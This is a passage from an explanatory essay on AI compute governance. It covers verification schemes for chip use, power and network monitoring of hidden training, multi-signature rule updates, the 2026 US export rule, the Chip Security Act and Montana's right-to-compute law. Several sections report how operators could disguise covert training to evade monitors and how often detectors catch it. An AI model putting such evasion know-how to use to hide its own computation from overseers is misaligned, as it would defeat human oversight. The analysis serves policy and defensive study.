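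In the near term, a government could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP reasonably well without monitoring gamers. At the speed assumed earlier for a good gaming card, about 53,000 cards could perform that many operations in a year, and there are far more gamers than that, but the cards would have to communicate over home connections. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, roughly 70,000 times what a home connection of 100 megabits a second can carry. Folding@Home could manage with slow connections because each computer did its share of the work almost alone. Howard points to research on training across distant machines, which narrows the gap, but even if the gap closed, it would be hard to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers in secret. If the limit fell to 10^23, 53 cards would be enough, and his objection would be much stronger.

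Instead of such rules, Howard would regulate how people use AI. He would make them liable for the harm they cause, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers. He would also support openly published models, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. This approach avoids inspecting chips, but it relies on catching misuse before it does irreparable damage, or on defences good enough to withstand it. Liability does little to deter someone who is planning a catastrophe and doesn't expect to face trial.

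### Concentration without controls

Supporters of controls can answer both writers by pointing to size. The runs they most want to limit need thousands of chips in one place, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* stresses that these are very different from normal consumer hardware. A rule about 10,000 chips doesn't necessarily affect everyone who owns one, even if the chip is general-purpose in principle. In the cloud company example, considering size cleared 997 customers, though it still required some invoices and identity checks. It didn't clear the climate institute or the drug company, so thedavidsj's point about uranium still applies to large legitimate users, and will apply to more of them if the thresholds fall.

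Supporters can also reply that power may concentrate without any controls. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, which does not defend chip controls, treats AI as fundamentally a matter of power concentrating in large technology firms. Howard himself describes how this happens without regulation, as companies with the best models use them to build better ones and companies with the most users collect the most data. He says that licensing would make this worse, which is plausible, but without a powerful regulator, power may still go to a few companies rather than to a broad public with equal access.

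Companies don't command police forces, and a regulator who could deny them chips might add their power to the state's. But a government that ignored its courts could seize a handful of giant data centres without any law on chips. The US Commerce Department relied on existing export powers when its letter of June 2026 took a leading model offline within a day. Democratic backsliding therefore makes the future more dangerous with or without chip controls, and it counts against the controls only to the extent that they give a ruler something he could not otherwise take. A remote shut-off switch in every chip would do that, because it would reach machines that police would otherwise have to find, but a list of data centres already visible from space would add little.

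The claim that control could become permanent is harder to rebut with either reply, because it concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. It also limits who can use the argument, since people who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology have little reason to think chip controls would make a dictator impossible to remove. They can still object that the controls are costly or intrusive.

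## Checking how chips are used without reading users' data

In the example of the cloud company, the inspector could not clear the drug company without looking at its code and data. Researchers have proposed several methods that would keep both secret, though thedavidsj doubts that any can work well enough. So far researchers have mostly published designs, simulations and tests on single chips.

### Shavit's fingerprints and spot checks

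*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out in detail an early design that relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file that identifies it like a fingerprint. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

During training, each chip's memory holds some of the model's parameters. At random times, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) copies those parameters to the owner's storage and keeps a hash of them for the inspector. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and periodic copies of the model, and gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript.

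To check a transcript, the two sides use a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. The owner loads the real files there. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. It can also test whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by adding up the operations or searching the training data for code used in cyberattacks. The inspector learns whether the run passed without seeing the data.

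An owner could still hide some chips or tamper with their firmware, so inspectors also examine a random sample by hand. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly takes a training run 10^25 operations past the legal limit within 30 days. At full speed, that takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. If each chip logs a fingerprint every ten days on average, the chance that it has logged at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. So each chip that inspectors pick has about a 3.6 per cent chance of exposing the run. They need to examine about 63 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching it, since 0.964^63 is about 0.1. (Real chips run below full speed, so the company would need more of them and would be easier to catch.)

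Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could do this worldwide for ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged large gaps in the design. Nobody knew how to reliably detect a transcript forged by someone willing to spend a great deal on it. The firmware could not tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. A single fingerprint also does not show how large a training run was, so even someone doing small experiments on a monitored chip would have to keep transcripts.

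### Putting the check inside the chip

Cloud companies already sell a partial solution called confidential computing. The processor keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model this way and publishes which versions of the model and its software it has approved. An inspector could confirm the version without seeing any user's question.

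This is the most mature of the methods, but it requires trust in the chipmaker. It is also less secure against the chip's owner, because someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, as Shavit notes. That may be acceptable when a regulator checks a domestic company, but it is a serious weakness when one government checks another.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version for use between rival states. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which would handle everything that enters or leaves. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign statements.

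The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts for the work their chips do and combine them into broader claims. For example, the system could add up the shares of a training run reported by three chips and show the inspector only that the total was below the limit. A data centre could also prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run. Its receipts would have to account for all of its chips' capacity, including idle time, so that none was left for undeclared work.

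Both sides would have to trust the design, the factory and the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be open source and the enclosure to withstand attacks by states, and they think the work could take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also covers faster options, such as retrofitting existing hardware or changing only the firmware.

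No chip can check what people do with its results. If someone uses a model to search for flaws in a computer system, the guarantee processor cannot determine whether that person means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Cryptography might remove the need for trusted chips. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true, such as "this program produced this result", without learning anything else. But Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs about neural networks were too inefficient for the largest training runs. The practical substitute is to rerun a sample of the work in a place both sides trust.

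### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can also measure a chip's power draw from outside. During training, the power draw changes in a recognisable way when the chip updates the model's parameters after each batch of data. This update doesn't happen when a chip is only running a model to answer questions.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, discussed earlier, looks for training in the chip's own measurements. Its dataset includes 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. But the operator's software reports these measurements, so the operator could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI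 work.

Both of those classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work, and it flagged anything else. This experiment also used one H200.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole building. Chips that train a model together tend to compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. A meter that takes two readings a second can follow this pattern.

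| Test | Training detected | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | 98% accuracy overall | 43% detected | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% accuracy overall | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson, probe on one chip | All 188 hidden episodes, after a median of 3 seconds | No disguise tuned to this detector | One in 8.8 hours |
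| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated building | At least 96% within five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected over a day | 1% per five minutes; 0.1% per run in the day-long test |

Disguises also make training less efficient. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale tests, the disguise that worked best against the building's meter required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

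One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms that did not appear on many chips at once, since a large training run occupies thousands. But nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster, and the model in Kimpson's test had only 168 million parameters. His method can also fail dangerously if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record the permitted work, because the detector can then learn to accept training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

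A power meter cannot record a prompt directly, but detailed measurements can reveal more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model were active. A meter for the whole building seems much safer because it combines the power use of thousands of chips. To measure individual chips, an inspector could use a slower probe, since the classifier in Gargiulo and Kulp's study worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings. They did not test whether slower readings would protect users' text.

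Another method, which Plan A would also use, is to record network traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the original messages to a secure cluster. The cluster reruns the model to check that the declared work would have produced those messages.

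The operator can monitor the line to the inspector and confirm that it carries only hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. But someone must guard the building to make sure no cable bypasses the device. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### A data centre that declares only inference

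Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips uses one chatbot model to answer ten million requests a day, and its operator declares that no models are trained there. A thorough check could combine these methods as follows.

| Step | What the inspector receives | Where private text could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The operator declares its chips, model and workload | Serial numbers and a hash of the model | Nowhere |
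| Inspectors count the chips and look for tampering | The count and any signs of damage | Nowhere, unless they open the storage drives |
| Inspectors record the power pattern of permitted work | Power readings | In detailed readings, if the operator uses real conversations instead of test prompts |
| Meters watch for any other pattern | Alarms, or the readings themselves | In detailed readings from single chips |
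| Network devices hash all traffic | Hashes | At the device, if the text passes through it unencrypted, and in the operator's archive |
| A secure cluster reruns a random sample of requests | "Match" or "no match" for each | Inside the cluster |
| Inspectors reach a verdict | Whether the evidence fits the declaration | In any investigation of a mismatch |

The archive is the biggest risk to users. If inspectors pick 3,200 of one day's ten million requests, each request has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of entering the secure cluster. But the operator has to store all of them in readable form, because it does not know which ones the inspectors will pick. That conflicts with zero data retention, the promise some AI providers make not to store what users send or receive. Hackers could also steal the archive, or a government could demand it by court order, without breaking any of the cryptography.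 If the inspectors chose their sample every day, the operator could delete the rest soon afterwards, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Mismatches are also hard to interpret, because a model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different hardware. Some honest records will therefore fail an exact comparison, and someone has to decide whether a failure is innocent. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could examine disputed material in a controlled room and take away only what they remember. That person would still read the conversations, but eventually an AI agent that reports only its conclusion might do the inspection instead.

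Even a clean result leaves some doubt. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in 1,000, but only a 27 per cent chance if the operator misreports one in 10,000. The network check catches only results that leave the building, so the inspectors need the power meters to detect a model that is trained and kept inside. The meters cannot prove that the declared work took place, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats as a separate problem to be addressed by methods such as rerunning the work.

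For a rule about training, these methods address much of the complaint about intrusion. In most cases, an inspector could reach a fairly confident verdict without reading any conversations, though the archive would leave users worse off than zero data retention does. Enforcing a rule about what users may ask would still require examining their conversations.

These methods only partly meet thedavidsj's challenge to pick out the excessively risky uses and leave nearly all others alone. The power tests distinguish training from inference, but they don't show whether the training is dangerous. Shavit's trusted cluster could in principle check for that, but only if regulators can define "dangerous" precisely enough for a program to test.

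Guarantee processors could protect privacy better by replacing the archive with receipts. But they would handle everything that enters or leaves the chip, so anyone able to change their software might use them to spy on users.

### Who can change the rule

None of these methods removes the risk of capture. That risk depends on whether a chip only reports how it is used or also enforces rules, and on who can change those rules.

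An enforcing chip would work much like the digitally licensed chip that Sastry and colleagues sketched, with a signed update due about every three months. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if a chip needs such a licence for general use, the licence is effectively a remote off-switch.

David Dalrymple, one of the co-authors, originally imagined chips whose rules would limit all future rules, for instance by forbidding any update that made a chip report on its owner. Petrie and colleagues conclude that this is most likely not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define ideas such as "reporting home" and "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to detect them in any future update, and put that test in a firmware layer that nobody could correct later. Governments also might not agree to restrict themselves in this way.

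The alternative is to require several signatures for any change, as with the start switch for risky training runs. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a device accepts a new rule only if enough authorised people, say 60 of 100, have signed it, and suggests using this to require a parliamentary majority. That would stop a rogue official from changing the rules alone, but a government that controls parliament could still pass any rule it liked.

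*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes dividing the signing keys among countries. In the basic version, every state or bloc with approval power must sign a new rule, so any one of them can block it. Because the old rules expire, a deadlock could shut down every chip, so a majority can extend the existing rules for another period.

With three approvers and two signatures needed for an extension, any two approvers can threaten the third with a shutdown. Requiring only one signature would prevent this, but it would also let a single state agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. The paper suggests ways to detect this but leaves the details to further research.

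Shared keys protect countries from one another better than they protect citizens from their own governments. The paper predicts that rules requiring international consensus will stay focused on real security threats. That seems plausible when one state wants to harm another's AI industry. But if all the approving governments disliked the same kind of model, perhaps one that helped dissidents avoid censorship, none would have a reason to veto a rule against it. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the system by producing them without the guarantee processor.

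Safer options exist, but each has a drawback. The designers could let rules become looser but never stricter. Governments couldn't add abusive rules later, but they also couldn't force owners to fix a security flaw or respond to a new danger. The designers could also include a permanent "bill of rights" that always allows computing on small clusters, even after a licence expires. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this technically very challenging for early versions.

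The simplest option is for chips to verify claims but never enforce anything. The paper argues that this would not significantly increase a government's ability to abuse its power, because the owner always knows what the chip is proving and can refuse an unlawful request. But a government could punish the refusal, and Shavit says that refusing to cooperate would be a sign of guilt. Owners would then depend on the courts for protection. Still, an official could not disable a data centre remotely, so the risk of capture would be much smaller than with an off-switch.

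### Cheaper checks and lower thresholds

Better verification could make it easier for governments to expand the controls by making them less expensive to enforce. Under Shavit's system, a lower threshold costs more to enforce because smaller runs use fewer chips, so inspectors have to check more chips to find them. He estimates that checking a company with 100,000 H100s for runs of about 10^26 operations takes 60 chip inspections a year, while checking for runs of 3 × 10^23 takes 24,300. That expense gives governments a reason to leave small developers alone.

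Chips that enforce rules automatically would remove much of that expense. A government or group of governments could lower the limit by changing a number in the next update, and the new limit would apply to every equipped chip without any extra visits. So the hardware that might protect privacy best could also make the controls cheapest to expand.

Extending the monitoring to ordinary computers would be harder, because they would need new hardware. That offers some protection, since a government could hardly add a guarantee processor to every gaming card in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that enforcement features belong only on specialised AI chips and not on personal communication devices. But pressure to extend the monitoring might arise if people learned to train large models on consumer chips. Although Shavit objected to policing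 personal computers, he wrote in an appendix to his paper that regulators might then need a different approach, and that it might be possible to retrofit those chips for similar monitoring.

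## Chip-tracking rules and right-to-compute laws, 2025 to 2026

No government has yet adopted anything as elaborate as a guarantee processor. In January 2026 the United States imposed customer checks, security conditions and independent testing on some sales of AI chips, but the same rule made it easier to sell chips to China.

### The January 2026 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, had been applying a "presumption of denial" to advanced chips bound for China, so officials refused a licence unless the exporter had an unusually good case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Announcing the change, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology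 industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). President Trump had also promised that 25 per cent of the money from the sales would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

An exporter who wants the easier review has to meet these conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| Supply | American buyers will not have to wait, and China gets at most half as much of the product as US customers have received |
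| End use | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work |
| Customer checks | A description of how the buyer screens its own customers, to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely |
| Remote users | A list of cloud customers located in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Trained models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission |
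| Physical security | A description of how the buyer protects the chips |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory confirms the chips' performance before each shipment, and may test a sample |

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China. The condition on trained models is the broadest, because it restricts what the buyer's customers may do with the results of their computing. But officials rely on the buyer's word and don't inspect any workloads.

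These duties apply only to exports from the United States to China and Macau. Exporters who don't provide the certificate face the old presumption of denial. A company in Ohio that buys H200s has no new duties, although the exporter must tell BIS how many it has sold in the United States.

The rule also gives officials a good deal of discretion. BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", for instance by writing to an exporter. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses the easier review until it picks another laboratory. BIS also issued the rule without inviting public comment, as US export law allows. These powers give someone who fears capture more reason to worry than the customer checks do.

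### Is this what the critics feared?

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander cites the January rule in reply to people who call Plan A's chip regulations dystopian. He lists the rule's customer checks, promises about trained models, security conditions and laboratory tests, and says the Trump administration "quietly enacted" them all six months before Plan A appeared. As far as he knows, none of the people warning about Plan A said anything about them.

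Alexander's list is broadly accurate, except that he says the laboratory must receive every chip. He acknowledges that the controls were part of a plan to sell chips to China, but this weakens his comparison more than he admits. The January rule loosened a near-ban, and a Chinese company that dislikes the conditions can decline to buy, whereas an American company that already owns chips could not decline a national registry. A critic could therefore consistently accept the rule and oppose similar duties at home. His example does show that governments can run customer checks and chip tests as ordinary paperwork, without reading what users compute.

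In early 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that compared AI chips to enriched uranium. In his review, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he called the paper's proposals for enforcing export controls "deeply ordinary". He wrote that a small minority describes such enforcement as a call for a global totalitarian surveillance state. He dismissed that description as "Obvious Nonsense" because the same kind of enforcement already exists in many industries.

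Millions of people live under rules for medicines, weapons and bank transfers that are comparable to checking chip buyers and tracing shipments, and they don't live in a police state. This is a good answer to people who think such rules are totalitarian in themselves. But a precedent in another industry doesn't show that a measure is harmless, since some existing surveillance may be excessive too. The paper also discusses geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Mowshowitz mentions this without asking whether it is equally ordinary, though few industries let a government disable a product after the sale.

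### The Chip Security Act

The January rule relies mainly on documents, and smugglers can forge them or set up a company that disappears after the sale. Servers with advanced Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and in November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

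The Chip Security Act is meant to show where exported chips end up. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*), and eight members of the House of Representatives introduced a matching bill. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), before exporting AI chips, their makers would have to include technology that verifies the chips' location. The obvious candidate was the test described earlier, in which a server times a chip's reply to a signal.

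The bill's supporters are mostly worried about China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that the chips will not reach the Chinese military. Dorsey (2026) made a similar argument in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The bill's sponsors also presented tracking as a way to relax other controls. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries.

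The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give companies more choice than the original proposal. An exporter could satisfy the Commerce Department with regular site inspections, signed statements from a trusted American company that controls the chips, or software location checks. The department would have a year to write the final rule.

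The amendment would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips. That would include American companies, but only for chips they send abroad. The Congressional Budget Office expected companies to have this information readily available, according to its analysis of the committee's version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

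The budget office estimated that the bill would require ten more federal employees and cost $12 million by 2031. Ten people could not monitor the world's computer users themselves, but a small budget limits surveillance less when the monitoring is automated, and the department could make companies collect the data at their own expense.

### What the bill would leave open

Huizenga's amendment contains several protections against expansion of its scope. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and the Commerce Department would have to keep updating the definition so that it covers only those chips. A list based only on speed would cover more ordinary computers as they improved. Mast made the same distinction in January 2026, when his committee debated another chip-export bill. "This is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions," he said, according to Roll Call.

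The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the department to require an off-switch or geofencing, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Supporters can fairly cite this as evidence that the bill is narrow, but the wording is weaker than a ban. If the department already had another power to require an off-switch on exported chips, the bill would leave that power intact. The bill also says that it doesn't limit the department's other enforcement authority. But that authority comes from export law, so it would be a poor basis for a registry of chips that never leave the country.

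The bill could also become stricter over time. Within two years, and then every year for three more, the department would have to study possible improvements, covering ways to prevent tampering and, if it thought it appropriate, "unauthorized use" of the chips. It could then require the improved mechanisms on later exports, though it would have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Congress would thus have approved in advance a possible move from checking a chip's location to controlling how its owner uses it, at least abroad.

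Foreign buyers generally have less protection. The amendment defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Commerce Department names. The department can also require stricter mechanisms in some regions than in others. A cloud company in Malaysia has no representation in Congress and would probably find it hard to challenge such a decision.

By July 2026 the Senate was preparing to include the Chip Security Act in its defence bill, according to the Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the defence bill included the Act and two other chip bills, none of which the Trump administration had endorsed. A scandal then added to the pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November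 after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US criminal investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Huang returned within two weeks.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include all three bills in the final defence package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

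One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports. The Commerce Department can currently allow or block them without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The version that Mast's committee approved in January would let Congress stop a licence by joint resolution. This would protect against capture only when officials are too lenient, and would not help an exporter whom they unfairly refuse a licence.

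### What Nvidia and Beijing objected to

Beijing was among the first to object to tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, pointing to American lawmakers' calls for tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", a secret way for outsiders to get in. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits, and Washington had just agreed to let sales resume. Nvidia firmly denied the accusation, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

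Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such features and should never have them, because hackers would eventually find any backdoor. He recalled the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber accepted features like remote wiping on a smartphone, which users choose and control.

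The security argument deserves weight even though Nvidia had a commercial reason to make it. A year earlier, Sastry and colleagues had also warned that hackers might seize control of a remote shut-off switch. The argument is strong against off-switches and hidden access, but much weaker against a location check that the owner knows about, because such a check need not let anyone into the chip or reveal what it is computing.

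Nvidia also wanted to keep its Chinese customers, who had reason to avoid chips that might send data to the US government. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Its position on tracking changed with the politics. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it.

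The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, made a similar complaint about the trade associations. It said the associations wanted proof that tracking worked at global scale before any law required it, but opposed the law that would produce that proof. Working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 already existed.

On 30 November 2026, in the week Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. It began as an optional product that helped customers monitor their own equipment. Reber's defence of optional features doesn't cover a tool that customers must install, although the software still has no off-switch and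 doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia. Nvidia could impose the requirement through its contracts without waiting for Congress, and its customers have few other places to buy such chips.

Beijing's motives were mixed as well. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so suspicion of Nvidia serves its industrial policy. But any government has good reason to worry about foreign hardware that could report on its data centres or shut them down, and American officials would worry too if the chips were Chinese.

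Nvidia was defending its products and sales, and China was defending its data centres, so these objections are not mainly about the liberty of ordinary people. Their evidence about security can still support a civil-liberties argument against an off-switch, because an abusive official could use any switch that a hacker could. But Nvidia's claim that tracking would be impractical became much less convincing once Nvidia itself required tracking.

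### Montana's right to compute

The most direct legal response to the fear of computing controls came from American states. In April 2025 Montana became the first to adopt a "right to compute" law, Senate Bill 212. It protects the private ownership and lawful use of computational resources, including hardware, software and algorithms. Any government restriction on them must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

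The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to laws. The government has to show that its purpose is important enough and that a less restrictive rule would not work. The act's examples of acceptable purposes include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. It also requires companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have a risk-management policy.

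The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for mostly conservative state legislators, has a Right to Compute Act built around the same test. In 2025 legislators in Ohio introduced a similar bill, and some in New Hampshire proposed adding the right to the state constitution. A constitutional right would be stronger than Montana's act, which the legislature can amend or repeal. The act therefore mainly restrains state agencies and local governments.

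If a Montana county required a licence for anyone who owned eight H100s, an owner could sue, and the county would probably lose unless it could show a specific danger that only licensing would prevent. A state cap on training runs above 10^26 operations might have a better chance, since preventing a catastrophe is clearly a compelling purpose. But the state would also have to show that the cap was necessary, which is difficult when the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. People who want to act before there is proof will see the test as a serious obstacle.

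The test may protect less against surveillance than its supporters hope. It applies to rules that restrict owning or using computers, and a ban on gaming cards would almost certainly fail it. But a registry might not count as a restriction if people could still buy and run whatever they wanted, and a court might also accept a rule that made cloud companies report their largest customers.

Montana's act also offers little protection against federal controls. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the federal government controls foreign trade. Montana therefore couldn't exempt a local company from the January export rule or from a federal licence requirement for running AI chips. The state could refuse to help enforce them, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal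 programme. Montana's police would not have to inspect data centres, but federal inspectors could do that themselves, and the sites are few and large enough that the inspectors would hardly need local help.

### Have the controls spread?

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the most ambitious US attempt to control AI chips worldwide. The rule let companies sell chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, capped sales to most other countries and kept the strict limits on China and other countries under arms embargoes. It also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries whose purchases it capped.

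| Date | Change | Effect on controls | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the diffusion rule | Tighter | Most of the world outside the US |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order on reporting large training runs | Looser | Inside the US |
| April 2025 | Montana adopts its right-to-compute act | Harder to impose | Montana |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department abandons the diffusion rule | Looser | Most of the world outside the US |
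| January 2026 | BIS allows case-by-case review for H200-level chips | Looser, with new conditions | China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department restricts shipments to Southeast Asia | Tighter | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and others |
| November 2026 | Nvidia requires tracking by some cloud companies | Tighter | Outside the US |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders put the Chip Security Act in the defence package | Tighter if it passes | Exported chips |

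Governments have loosened some of these controls, which counts against the claim that controls only ever tighten. The 2023 order, the only federal measure covered here that placed duties on domestic AI developers, is no longer in force. However, governments loosened the rules mainly for business and diplomatic reasons, which can change quickly. The diffusion rule had limited sales to countries such as Malaysia, and the department that abandoned it restricted sales there again a year and a half later.

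The controls that apply abroad have also moved from chips to their use. Chinese companies learned to rent chips in other countries instead of buying them, so officials began to regulate remote access. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals. According to CBS News, the department had already issued rules on remote access in November 2026, and Nvidia, which was carrying them out, supported legislation to give the rules explicit authority. The department acted while Congress was still deciding whether to confirm its power. Critics predict this kind of expansion, although this one was aimed at foreign companies.

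Rules aimed at foreigners can affect citizens too. A cloud company cannot know which customers are Chinese firms, or shell companies working for them, unless it checks everyone who rents a significant number of chips. If such rules ever covered data centres in the United States, American customers would also have to prove who they were. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 restricted only foreign access to a model, but it resulted in the model going offline.

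Some of the pressure to expand the rules comes from lawmakers who support the milder ones. Reuters reported that Foster's original 2025 plan would have prevented chips from starting up if they weren't licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act would only reveal where the chips had gone. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. If that bill covered only exported chips, it would be a harsher version of the existing policy. If it also covered American data centres, the federal government could decide which chips were allowed to run at home, and Montana's act could not prevent it.

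## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

The American controls described so far leave companies in the United States free to train the largest models they can afford. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop them. The four co-authors, who include Barnett, work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity and that developers are not on track to make it safe. They want a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, while researchers work on the problem, but they admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

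### What governments would agree to

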